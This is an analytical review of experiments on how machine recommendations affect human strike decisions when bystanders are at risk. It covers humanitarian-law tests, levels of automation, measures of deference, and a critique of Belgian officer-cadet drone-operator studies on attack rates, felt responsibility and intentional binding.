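# How machine advice changes human decisions to strike when bystanders may be killed

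## The strike decision, levels of assistance and how deference is measured

Decision-support systems are computer programs that give people information, risk estimates or recommendations but leave the decision to them. Armed forces use them for logistics, recruitment and intelligence, and increasingly for choosing what to attack. When bystanders are near the target, a strike may kill them, and the machine's advice may change how often people strike and how responsible they feel afterwards. Psychologists and military researchers have studied this in experiments where participants repeatedly choose whether to attack a hostile target while a machine gives them no help, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Many of the experiments are small or use simplified tasks, and several contradict each other, so it matters a good deal what each one measured.

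### The decision and its two legal tests

A drone operator watches a pickup truck that has stopped at the edge of a market. The rocket launcher on its bed points towards a base a few kilometres away. A strike may kill some of the five people standing within its blast radius, but if the operator holds fire, the rockets may kill soldiers at the base.

Such a strike has to pass two tests in international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. The first, according to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is distinction, which requires the target to be lawful. An attacker may aim only at combatants and other fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in the hostilities, and military objectives. A loaded rocket launcher is a lawful target, but if the tubes on the truck are drainpipes, the strike is unlawful even in an empty street.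 If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are.

The rule of proportionality concerns people and things in the blast other than the target. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude that state practice has made this a rule of customary law, both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. Collateral damage (death, injury or destruction suffered by people or things that were not the target) can therefore be lawful. A report of an expert meeting at the ICRC gives two conditions: the attacker must have taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce the harm, and must not have expected it to be excessive.

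*The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* says the legality of an attack depends on an honest evaluation of what commanders knew when they planned it, without hindsight. A strike that kills five people may be lawful if the commander had good grounds to expect no deaths, and one that kills nobody may be unlawful if the commander expected many. When a machine supplies the expected death toll, its estimate therefore becomes part of the legal test, even if a person launches the strike.

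The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel that opens with the organisation's own observations, mentions software that recognises targets, models the effects of weapons and estimates collateral damage. According to the observations, commanders may take the software's output into account but may not substitute it for human judgement. A person must decide whether the target is lawful and whether the harm is excessive, and that person and the commanders above remain responsible.

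In practice the line is harder to maintain, because the second test weighs unlike things and a machine outputs a number. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, lists tools that already influence proportionality assessments. They include casualty models, blast-radius calculations, tables that estimate the probability of civilian harm, and a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a preset figure for civilian deaths. She fears that comparing two figures will replace the weighing. If the screen shows 2.1 expected deaths and the cutoff is 5, the question can look settled. She grants that the same tools can help protect civilians. The ICRC's observations also include an argument for using them, which is that attackers are legally expected to assess information from all available sources and software can process more of it.

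### Stages and levels of assistance

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) supplied much of the vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines. It describes four stages at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action, and carrying the action out. At the market, a machine that only gathers information would steer the camera and put the drone feed next to a map. A machine that also analyses it would label the truck as a launcher and estimate a 40% chance that at least one of the five people dies. At the third stage the machine could recommend a strike, and at the fourth it would release the weapon.

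Military writers often classify the machine's outputs instead. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes descriptive uses (collecting and presenting data), predictive uses (finding patterns and estimating the probability of future events) and prescriptive uses (advising on what to do). One message can contain all three. The ICRC's observations give the example of a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, classifies it as a threat and recommends long-range artillery as the best response.

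The break between analysis and recommendation deserves attention, since it changes what is left for the person to do. An operator with a risk estimate still has to decide what risk is acceptable. A recommendation has that decision already built in. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) puts the point in terms of trust: imperfect help with gathering and analysing information can improve on unaided performance even at a reliability of 70%, while help with deciding depends more on how well people's trust matches the machine's quality, because they can only comply or not comply. (The 70% concerns performance in general. It is no licence for a task in which one error in ten kills a bystander.)

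How much of the decision the machine does is its level of assistance, which researchers also call level of autonomy or level of automation. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sets out a ladder made for weapons:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
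4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without any person taking part.

If the operator freezes or is looking elsewhere, a system that needs approval does not attack, but one that allows only a veto does. Sharkey considers attacking by default incompatible with the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He blames the need to veto quickly for the Patriot air-defence system shooting down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war, which killed three airmen. He also finds approval unacceptable, because people tend to accept what the computer presents, and he would tolerate a list of targets only if the operator has the time and attention to examine each one. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, and his guidelines are advocacy, but the ladder is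 useful even to readers who disagree with his verdicts.

Policy documents reduce the levels of assistance to three. The human is "in the loop" and must authorise the attack, "on the loop" and supervises, possibly with a short time to veto, or "off the loop". Bode argues that a human in the loop at the very end of the process may add only the appearance of control, and that attention to this last step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. The ICRC describes a similar problem, in which software merges many formerly separate judgements into one output that the person can only approve or refuse as a whole.

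Stages of the strike decision are easy to confuse with levels of assistance. A machine can produce the whole collateral damage estimate without recommending anything, or recommend a strike while the operator has to count the bystanders by eye. An experiment with Belgian cadets, for example, compared three levels of assistance. If a higher level adds both a risk estimate and a recommendation, either could cause a change in behaviour, and researchers can separate their effects only by adding a condition with just one of them.

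### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical work. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by striking drainpipes that the software has labelled "launcher". In an error of omission, the operator misses something the machine did not flag, such as two children behind a truck.

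Sharkey attributes the tendency to defer to fast, automatic thinking, which fills gaps with a coherent story and ignores missing evidence. An observer may mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or take a man firing a gun for a hostile fighter when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. A computer's suggestion can lead people to form such a story. Bode adds that stress and high stakes strengthen the tendency, and the ICRC observes that it is strongest when the output fits what the user already expected. The 2010 review found complacency (slack monitoring of the machine when other tasks compete for attention) in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

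Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it came from a machine when one would follow the same advice from a person. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) attribute under-use to people's confidence in their own ability to decide and to a belief that the machine's advice is inferior.

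A person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because they are measured against different baselines. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, while algorithm aversion is relying on it less than on a human adviser who gives the same advice. Suppose that an operator follows 70% of a machine's wrong recommendations to strike but would have followed 85% of them from a human analyst. She relies on the machine far too much, and she also discounts its advice because it comes from a machine. Her reliance can also change with conditions. At the end of a night shift with several screens to watch, she may accept a vehicle label that she would have checked at noon. An hour later, she may balk at a recommendation to fire on a crowded street because she thinks that a machine should not be giving it.

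An experiment needs a human adviser for comparison to demonstrate algorithm aversion, no matter how often participants reject the machine. It can demonstrate errors of commission only if the machine is sometimes wrong, and errors of omission are hard to detect if the machine always gives a verdict.

### Attack rate and deference

The attack rate is the share of trials in which the participant chooses to strike. It matters because, other things equal, more strikes near bystanders mean more bystander deaths. Deference means choosing what the machine recommends when one would otherwise have chosen differently. The attack rate is nearly useless for measuring deference because it doesn't include what the participant would have chosen without the recommendation.

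Two hypothetical operators each see 100 trials. The machine recommends striking in 50 and holding fire in the other 50. The first operator copies every recommendation and so strikes 50 times. The second ignores the machine and tosses a coin, and also strikes about 50 times, roughly 25 of them against the machine's advice. Both have an attack rate of about 50%, although the first defers completely and the second not at all.

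A better measure is the attack rate when the machine recommends a strike minus the attack rate when it recommends holding fire. Someone who always copies the machine's recommendation scores 100 percentage points (100 − 0), while someone who decides by coin toss scores 0 (50 − 50).

This measure is still flawed, because a competent operator and a competent machine looking at the same truck will often agree even if neither influences the other. Suppose the machine is right in 80 of the 100 trials, correctly recommending a strike in 40 and holding fire in 40. In the other 20, it wrongly recommends a strike in 10 and holding fire in 10. A third operator never looks at the recommendation but judges well, striking in 90% of the trials that call for a strike and 10% of those that do not. A fourth also judges well but relies on the machine. He follows all of its correct advice, strikes in 6 of the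 10 trials where it wrongly recommends a strike, and strikes in 4 of the 10 where it wrongly recommends holding fire. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Operator | Strikes in 100 trials | Difference, all advice | Difference, right advice | Difference, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the machine | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores it, tosses a coin | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores it, judges well | 50 | 48 | 80 | −80 |
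| Judges well, leans on it | 50 | 84 | 100 | 20 |

The third operator scores 48 points over all advice, which makes her look fairly deferential even though the machine had no effect on her. Separating right from wrong advice shows the problem. When the machine is wrong, she mostly holds fire if it recommends a strike and mostly strikes if it recommends holding fire, so the difference becomes negative.

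The average of the last two columns measures deference separately from the operator's own judgement. Write *p* for the attack rate, with a first letter for what the situation calls for and a second for what the machine recommends (S for strike, H for hold). The difference for right advice is *p*(SS) − *p*(HH), and for wrong advice *p*(HS) − *p*(SH). Their sum equals [*p*(SS) − *p*(SH)] + [*p*(HS) − *p*(HH)]. Each bracket keeps the situation fixed and changes only the recommendation, so half the sum is the average effect of the advice. This is 100 points for the copier, 0 for both operators who ignore the machine, and 60 for the one who leans on it.

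The situations with right and wrong advice have to be equally hard, which experimenters can arrange by choosing at random where the machine errs. If it errs only on unclear images, people will seem to defer when they are merely unsure. Wrong advice is also usually scarce, which makes estimates for single participants imprecise. With 10 trials of each kind, an operator whose true attack rate is 50% in both has a standard error of about 22 points on the wrong-advice difference, so the study needs enough participants to compensate.

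### First answers and final answers

Outside the military, most researchers find out what a person would have decided without advice by asking them. In the judge-advisor design, the participant decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common scores. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. Weight of advice, which is used for answers on a scale, is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. An operator who first expects 2 deaths, sees an estimate of 6 and settles on 3 has a weight of advice of (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25.

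Neither score accounts for whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis, who found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, describe several measures that do. The traditional one counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance. It therefore counts operators as over-reliant even if they had already made the same mistake alone. A newer approach uses only the trials in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. It measures how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice (relative AI reliance), and how often people who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Raees and Papangelis also warn against substituting trust ratings for these measures, since people may report high trust in a system only because it agrees with them, or may distrust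 a system but have to rely on it anyway.

In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. This design is a weaker match for strike decisions because it makes participants think the case through on their own, which a hurried operator with a recommendation already on the screen may never do. When the advice is shown from the start, researchers have no first answer to compare with the final one, so they need an unaided group or the strike-minus-hold difference instead.

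All of these measures also need a correct answer to score against. Distinction has one, because the experimenter knows whether the figure on the screen was an enemy, but proportionality does not. The problem is greatest in conflict trials, where both striking and holding fire may lead to deaths. Some researchers score these trials by the lowest-loss choice, the option with the fewest expected deaths on one's own or the protected side, which some papers call the utilitarian choice. By that standard, a participant who refuses to kill the five people at the market to save six soldiers has under-relied on a machine that recommended the strike. Many people, and perhaps a military lawyer, would describe the refusal differently. When the correct answer depends on a moral rule, researchers can still measure deference, but calling it over- or under-reliance assumes that rule.

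### Felt responsibility, agency and intentional binding

Felt responsibility is how responsible participants say they are for a decision, rated on a scale, for instance from 0 to 100 after each trial. Ratings are direct and easy to collect, but they are sensitive to wording. The same person can give different ratings when asked "How responsible are you for the decision?" and "How responsible are you for the deaths?" People also know which answer makes them look good, and an officer cadet has probably learned that officers take responsibility for their decisions. A low rating does not reduce anyone's legal responsibility.

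The sense of agency is narrower than the sense of responsibility. It is the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action, as when a person presses a switch and a light comes on, but not when she watches the light come on by itself. A person can have one sense without the other. A commander may feel responsible for a strike that a subordinate carried out while she was asleep, without feeling that she caused it. A soldier who fires on an order may clearly feel that he caused the explosion and still believe the decision was somebody else's.

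Because people often report such experiences inaccurately or adjust their answers to look better, some experimenters use an indirect measure based on intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it was. In a common version, the participant presses a key, hears a tone after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and estimates the delay in milliseconds. If the true delay averages 500 milliseconds, and participants' estimates average 420 after a free choice and 470 after following a machine's recommendation, the underestimate has shrunk from 80 milliseconds to 30. Researchers usually interpret such a change as evidence that the recommendation weakened the sense of agency.

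Estimates of short intervals also change with attention and with how predictable the tone is, so the two conditions must match in everything except who made the choice. Single estimates are noisy, so the method needs many repetitions, and by the fortieth simulated strike a participant may no longer be thinking about bystanders. The method also concerns the link between a key press and a tone half a second later, and it is unclear how closely that tracks what a person feels about a death on the screen. If binding falls while ratings of responsibility stay the same, that does not show that participants lied in their ratings.

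## Belgian cadets with three levels of assistance

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 officer cadets at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide whether to fire on an enemy when friendly soldiers might be close by. The researchers varied how much a decision-support system helped them. The cadets felt less responsible as the assistance increased, but their attack rate did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that the machine had no influence, because under this design even a cadet who always followed its advice would have attacked about half the time.

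The people at risk were allied troops, not civilians. The proportionality rule concerns harm to civilians, so the cadets did not have to apply it. Using allies also removes much of the difficulty of judging proportionality, because the cadets only had to compare allied deaths with allied deaths. The target was always an enemy, so they did not have to apply the rule of distinction either. How a cadet treats a risk to comrades may not predict well how he would treat a risk to civilians he does not know.

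Salatino and colleagues call their experiment a pilot study, and its main purpose was to develop a task for later research. No peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared. The University of Lille's repository still lists the study as a preprint. A list of Salatino's recent publications at the Royal Military Academy includes the same team's peer-reviewed studies on the AI adviser's behaviour and on time pressure, but not this one.

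### The task

The cadets (24 men and 7 women, average age 22) were in their third or fourth year and knew some of the law of armed conflict. Each sat at a laptop showing a simulated radar screen, a grid of 50 by 50 dark cells. A hundred light grey cells each marked a group of ten allies, and their positions changed from trial to trial. In two-thirds of the trials, a single white cell marked an enemy. The cadet had up to 15 seconds to press the left arrow to attack or the right arrow to hold fire, then pressed a key again to confirm or change the choice.

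The study used three types of trial. In no-risk trials, an enemy was present and no allies were close enough to be hurt. In no-enemy trials, there was nothing to attack. In conflict trials, one, two or three groups of allies stood near the enemy, all at the same distance.

The cadets knew the consequences of each choice from their instructions. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy, but allies in the ring of cells next to it would have a 50% chance of dying too. The chance fell by ten percentage points with each ring, to 10% in the fifth, and allies further away were safe.

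Each cadet completed three blocks of 45 trials, 15 of each type, with a different level of assistance in each block. At the lowest level, clicking on the enemy turned the sixth ring of cells blue to mark the edge of the danger zone. The cadet still had to count the rings and do the sum. The middle level added a 12-step scale, from yellow to red, that showed the risk of allied losses if the cadet attacked. The highest level kept the blue marker and added a yes or no recommendation on whether to attack. Nobody told the cadets how the software reached its answer.

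The highest level included the recommendation but not the risk scale, so each can be compared with the marker alone. The middle and highest levels are harder to compare with each other, because moving from one to the other both removes the scale and adds the recommendation.

### The expected-loss calculation

The software recommended whichever choice had the lower expected loss of allies. Holding fire always meant losing 5 allies. The expected loss from striking was the number of allies in the danger zone multiplied by each one's chance of dying. With 30 allies in the fifth ring, the expected loss was 30 × 0.10 = 3, so the software recommended a strike. With 20 allies in the third ring, it was 20 × 0.30 = 6, so the software recommended holding fire.

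Three group sizes and five distances give 15 combinations, with these expected losses from a strike:

| Allies at risk | 50% (ring 1) | 40% (ring 2) | 30% (ring 3) | 20% (ring 4) | 10% (ring 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Seven of the figures are below 5 and favour striking, seven are above 5 and favour holding fire, and one is a tie. A cadet who always made the lowest-loss choice would therefore strike in 7 or 8 of the 15 conflict trials, an attack rate of 47% or 53%, depending on his choice in the tied trial.

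The lowest-loss rule compares only expected losses, so it gives no weight to two other concerns a soldier might have. One is how the risk is spread. If thirty allies each face a 10% risk and live or die together, there is a one-in-ten chance of losing all thirty. If their fates are independent, at least one will almost certainly die, since the chance that everyone survives is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The expected loss is 3 in both cases. The other concern is who does the killing. Some people think it is worse to kill comrades with one's own weapon than to fail to stop an enemy from killing them, and they might hold fire even when striking has the lower expected loss.

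### Why the attack rate could hardly move

The cadets reacted to the three types of trial much as the authors had hoped:

| | Conflict | No risk | No enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | 54.2% | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Lowest-loss choices | 84.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Average response time | 4.6 s | 2.3 s | 2.8 s |

They understood the task, and they took about twice as long when allies were in danger.

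Salatino and colleagues predicted that cadets would attack more often at higher levels of assistance, reasoning that a weaker sense of agency and responsibility would affect their moral decisions. The level of assistance had no significant effect on the attack rate (p = .07, with a cut-off of .05). If assistance made no difference, variation at least this large would occur about 7% of the time.

The direction of the change is important when a result is this close to the cut-off, but the authors do not report the attack rate at each level of assistance. The rate could have risen with assistance, as they predicted, or fallen. Their raw data and scripts are on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so other researchers should be able to find out which.

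The researchers calculated beforehand that they needed 28 participants and recruited 31, but they excluded values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The degrees of freedom reported with the test imply that 27 cadets remained in the analysis of attack rates. Excluding outliers is common practice, but it is awkward in a study of moral choice, because it might remove a cadet who refuses ever to fire near comrades.

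The main problem is that the software recommended striking about as often as holding fire, and testing more cadets would not have solved it. The cadets struck in about 8 of the 15 conflict trials on average, but they might have struck just as often if they had obeyed every recommendation or defied every one.

The attack rate could still have revealed a general shift towards force, for example if working with a machine had made cadets more willing to fire regardless of what it displayed. The researchers predicted roughly this, and the experiment does not clearly support it. But deference to the machine would have moved the rate back towards one half, which could have hidden such a shift at the highest level of assistance.

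The researchers partly recognise the difficulty. They suggest that the cadets may have found the expected losses too easy to calculate, which would keep the attack rate near 50% at every level of assistance. They also consider that the level of assistance may not influence choices in moral dilemmas, but they would find this surprising after earlier military experiments, including one by Rovira and colleagues. The attack rate would be more informative if the machine's advice leaned towards attack or restraint, and the team later varied this leaning.

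### Whether the recommendation changed moral choices

The share of lowest-loss choices is a better measure here, because striking was the lowest-loss choice in some trials but not in others. This share was 94.1% with the marker alone, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. The difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant (p < .001), but neither the scale (p = .17) nor the recommendation (p = .089) differed significantly from the marker alone.

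Salatino and colleagues conclude from this that the system's input significantly changed the cadets' moral choices. However, the percentages pool all 45 trials in a block, and 30 of those had an obvious answer. In those 30, there was either no enemy to shoot or no ally to hit, so the cadets faced little moral choice.

The paper does not report results for the conflict trials separately at each level, but they can be estimated because each type of trial makes up a third of a block. If the cadets did equally well in the easy trials at every level, the figure for conflict trials with the marker alone is 3 × 94.1 − 99.3 − 99.2, or about 84%. The same calculation gives about 79% for the risk scale and 89% for the recommendation.

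Accuracy in the easy trials may have varied slightly between blocks, but there were too few mistakes to account for the gap between the risk scale and the recommendation. Even if all of those mistakes had happened in the risk-scale block, the average gap in the conflict trials would still be about 5 points. The comparison between the recommendation and the marker alone is much less secure, because if all the easy-trial mistakes had happened in the marker block, the recommendation's advantage in conflict trials would shrink from about 5 points to less than 1.

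The differences in behaviour were small. Over a block of 45 trials, cadets made about 1.5 more lowest-loss choices with the recommendation than with the risk scale, and less than one more than with the marker alone.

The paper also suggests that recommendations influence choices whether or not the situation is morally challenging. The effect did not differ significantly between types of trial (p = .08), but this does not show that it was the same in all of them. It could hardly have been, because the cadets already made the lowest-loss choice in 99% of the easy trials, which left almost no room for improvement.

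The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the cadets made more lowest-loss choices with a recommendation than with a risk scale. It is unclear whether they did better with the recommendation than with the marker alone, and the risk scale may even have made their choices slightly worse. If it did, one possible reason is that the scale showed only the harm from attacking. An orange bar indicates danger to allies near the target, but not the deaths of the five who will die if the cadet does nothing. The order of the blocks, which the authors do not report, could also matter. If the recommendation always came last, the cadets had practised on 90 trials before they saw it.

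If the recommendation did improve on the marker alone, it could have done so by changing what the cadets thought was right or by correcting their arithmetic. This experiment cannot separate the two because the advice always followed the lowest-loss rule, so a cadet who deferred to the advice would make the same choices as one who multiplied correctly.

The strike-minus-hold difference overstates how much the cadets deferred to the software. By the estimates above, their attack rate in conflict trials was about 78 points higher when the software recommended a strike than when it recommended holding fire. But with the marker alone, when the cadets received no recommendation, their attack rates in the same two sets of situations already differed by about 68 points. The advice can therefore account for at most some 10 points, and even those could come from practice or chance.

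The experiment also could not detect automation bias or algorithm aversion, because the cadets never received advice that was incorrect by the experiment's own standard and had no human adviser for comparison.

Some signs suggest that the cadets did not simply copy the machine. They went against its advice in roughly one conflict trial in nine, if the estimate of 89% agreement is about right. Most of these decisions were probably not careless key-presses, because in the easy trials the cadets departed from the lowest-loss choice less than 1% of the time. The recommendation also did not speed up their decisions in conflict trials. The level of assistance affected response times only in no-enemy trials, where a quick "no" could save the cadet from searching 2,500 cells for an absent target.

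It would help to know which combinations caused the disagreements. A cadet who held fire with 20 allies in the fourth ring, where the expected loss is 4, may have miscounted by one ring, but one who held fire with 30 allies in the fifth ring is more likely to have balked at risking so many comrades. The paper's moral interpretation would be more convincing if the recommendation mainly changed choices of the second kind.

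The display may also have encouraged cadets to do arithmetic rather than reflect morally. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that the schematic radar screen probably made the situation hard to imagine. The victims were grey squares, and the cadets never learned how many had died, so they could not regret a bad strike or discover that ignoring the machine had led to deaths. An operator who watches people on a video feed and later reads a casualty report might respond differently to the same recommendation.

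### Felt responsibility

At the end of each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average was 84.1 with the marker alone, 71.7 with the risk scale and 58.6 with the recommendation. Ratings were significantly lower with the scale (p = .006) and with the recommendation (p < .001) than with the marker alone. The difference between the scale and the recommendation was not quite significant (p = .065).

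This is the clearest effect of assistance in the experiment, but the unusual scale can make it look larger than it was. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings of responsibility are about 92, 86 and 79, so the cadets still felt mostly responsible when the machine gave them instructions.

The risk scale lowered the ratings even though it recommended nothing and the cadets still had to decide how much risk to accept. If the effect is real, a machine may make people feel less responsible for a choice just by doing part of the analysis.

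The ratings have some weaknesses, however. Each cadet gave only one per level, covering the whole block, including the 30 trials with an obvious answer. The cadets experienced all three levels, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected different answers. The order of the blocks is not reported, which is a bigger concern for the ratings than for the choices. If every cadet started with the marker and finished with the recommendation, boredom could have produced the same steady decline. Random or balanced orders would largely rule this out.

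A lower rating may also be accurate. A cadet who received help with a decision could reasonably say it was less his own work and still care as much about the outcome. The question also concerned responsibility for the decisions, not for the deaths.

The authors expected cadets to attack more often when they felt less responsible, but the experiment leaves open whether feeling less responsible makes people readier to fire. Felt responsibility fell by 25 points while the attack rate did not change significantly. However, the attack rate was a poor measure of the machine's influence, and it is unknown whether the rate rose or fell. The authors also do not report whether the cadets whose ratings fell furthest were the ones who changed their behaviour.

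### Intentional binding and the timing flaw

After each confirmed choice, the cadets heard a tone and estimated its delay on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. The true delay was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. Salatino and colleagues subtracted each estimate from the average true delay of 500 milliseconds, so a larger score meant a shorter perceived delay and, by the usual interpretation, a stronger sense of agency.

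The researchers expected binding to weaken as assistance increased, as Berberian and colleagues had found in a flight simulator in 2012. Binding did not vary significantly with the level of assistance (p = .495), but it did vary with the type of trial, in the opposite direction to their prediction. Scores averaged 119 milliseconds in conflict trials, against 147 in no-risk trials and 146 in no-enemy trials. If the scores measure agency, the cadets felt less of it when allies were in danger. The researchers suggest that people may distance themselves from actions that could end badly.

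They also admit a flaw in their program. Each block contained 15 delays of each length, but the program distributed them across the trials without ensuring that every type of trial got five of each length. If the conflict trials got more of the long delays, the cadets would have been right to give longer estimates on them. Because the researchers subtracted all estimates from 500, those longer estimates would have looked like weaker binding.

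How much this matters depends on how the program shuffled the delays. If it drew a new order for each cadet and block, most of the imbalance should have averaged out. The difference in true delay between two types of trial would then have a standard error of about 9 milliseconds, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 or 28 milliseconds. If all the cadets received the same order, the imbalance would not have averaged out across cadets and could easily have produced the whole gap.

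The flaw cannot explain why binding did not change across the levels of assistance, because every block had the same mix of delays. The authors suggest that the three levels may have been too similar to affect this indirect measure. They also point to earlier studies in which binding and explicit reports did not match. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) is a more recent example. Participants pressed a key that triggered a computer's voice command, and a character on the screen then moved. Their time estimates showed binding for the voice command but not for the movement, yet in one condition they generally gave strong reports of having caused the movement.

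Another explanation is that intentional binding was the wrong tool for studying advice. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper about how magicians steer a spectator's choice, distinguishes the link between a person and a choice from the link between an action and its outcome, which is what intentional binding mainly concerns. A recommendation acts earlier, on the choice. The cadets may have felt that a decision was less their own when the machine had suggested it, but at every level of assistance they still pressed the key themselves and the same tone followed.

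## Belgian follow-ups on the adviser's leaning and time pressure

After the three-level experiment, the Belgian team gave the machine a leaning towards attack or restraint and, in a separate experiment, cut the time for a decision to as little as four seconds. The leaning influenced what cadets chose in conflict trials. Time pressure slightly lowered participants' sense of responsibility, but the team has not shown that it made them follow the machine more.

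The three-level experiment was published in 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Acta Psychologica*, according to *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026), an editorial by three members of the team. The article's title differs slightly from that of the 2023 preprint, and its analyses may differ too.

### An aggressive and a conservative adviser

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue again had cadets play drone operators, who decided whether to attack given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets completed three blocks, one without AI, one with an "Aggressive-AI" and one with a "Conservative-AI". Each block included conflict trials and two kinds of trial that posed no moral problem.

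This design fixes the main weakness of the three-level experiment, which balanced recommendations for and against attacking so evenly that deference did not show in the attack rate. Here the two advisers lean in opposite directions, so deference makes the attack rate higher with the adviser that favors attacking.

Suppose, for illustration, that in the same 15 conflict trials the aggressive AI recommends 12 strikes and the conservative AI recommends 3. A cadet who always follows the advice strikes 12 times in one block and 3 times in the other, a difference of 9, while a cadet who ignores it strikes equally often in both. If a cadet strikes 9 times with the aggressive AI and 6 times with the conservative AI, the difference is 3, so the advice has changed about a third of the choices it could have changed.

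The calculation assumes that the adviser's leaning affects choices only through its individual recommendations. That may be false. A cadet who has just seen eight recommendations to strike in a row could conclude that the machine always recommends striking and start ignoring its advice. The comparison would then understate how persuasive a single recommendation from a more balanced machine would be.

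The authors conclude that the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in conflict trials. This is better evidence of deference than the three-level experiment produced, but the conclusion covers several patterns with different effects on bystanders. If the cadet in the example strikes 8 times without AI, the aggressive adviser has added one strike and the conservative adviser has removed two. Another cadet might yield only to the aggressive adviser. Averaged over many operators, a mixed set of advisers would be safer for bystanders than no adviser under the first pattern, but more dangerous under the second.

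The AI's influence here also does not establish automation bias, because a cadet who gives in to the conservative AI in a conflict trial has not necessarily made a mistake. The experiment compared AI advice only with no AI, so it does not show whether an aggressive staff officer would have swayed the cadets just as much.

If the finding holds up, the engineer or commander who sets the threshold at which software recommends a strike partly decides how many strikes there will be, even when a person approves each one. Lowering the threshold would change some operators' choices without an order.

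### Responsibility fell with both advisers

Ratings of felt responsibility were lower with either AI than without one. A cadet who kills bystanders on a machine's advice has an obvious motive to share the blame. That motive is weaker with the conservative AI, which recommended restraint, although holding fire can also lead to deaths in a conflict trial. The drop with both advisers suggests that people discount their own part in a decision whenever something else has contributed to it, whatever it recommended. The three-level experiment is consistent with this, since even a risk scale that recommended nothing lowered the ratings.

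### The reversal in intentional binding

*Influence of AI behavior* found a significantly stronger implicit sense of agency in conflict trials, whereas in the earlier three-level study, binding (the implicit measure) was weaker in conflict trials than in easy ones.

The new result matches the team's original prediction. In the preprint on the three-level experiment, Salatino and colleagues expected stronger binding in conflict trials because Moretto and colleagues had found in 2011 that a moral context increases the sense of agency. When the data showed the opposite, Salatino's team pointed to the flaw in their timing program as one possible explanation. They also suggested that people may distance themselves from actions that could end badly, and that young cadets have a weaker sense of agency in general.

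The second explanation never fitted the results well. The same cadets completed all the trial types, so a generally weak sense of agency would have lowered their scores in the easy trials too. The first explanation is now doubtful too, because the later experiment produced the opposite of the predicted result.

Changes to the task may explain the reversal. The preprint recommends spreading the delays evenly across trial types, telling participants the outcomes of their decisions, and replacing the schematic radar screen with something with more moral and emotional weight. In the team's time-pressure experiment, reported in the same year, participants see a picture of the outcome after each choice, and their choices put civilians and infrastructure at risk as well as allies. If the experiment with the two advisers used similar material, the cadets may have felt more strongly that they had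 caused the deaths.

The timing flaw is the simpler explanation, because if it produced the weaker binding in the first experiment, there is no reversal to explain. Repeating the radar task with evenly distributed delays would settle this. Until then, neither result is good evidence of how a drone operator experiences a dangerous strike.

### Four seconds to decide

Time pressure deserves study because operators in recent wars have reportedly had very little time to review machine-proposed targets. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy, 9 of them women, with an average age of 26. The researchers expected hurried participants to rely too much on the AI and to make different moral decisions as a result.

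The participants again played drone operators, but this time a scenario described a group of enemies and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure. In clear attack trials, enemies were present and civilians and infrastructure were not at risk. In clear no-attack trials, either there were no enemies or the risk to civilians and infrastructure outweighed the military benefit. In conflict trials, an attack offered a military advantage but had a high potential to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could lead to the loss of allied troops.

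These scenarios come much closer to the legal rule of proportionality than the radar task did. Some of the no-attack trials are effectively cases where the target is lawful but an attack would be excessive.

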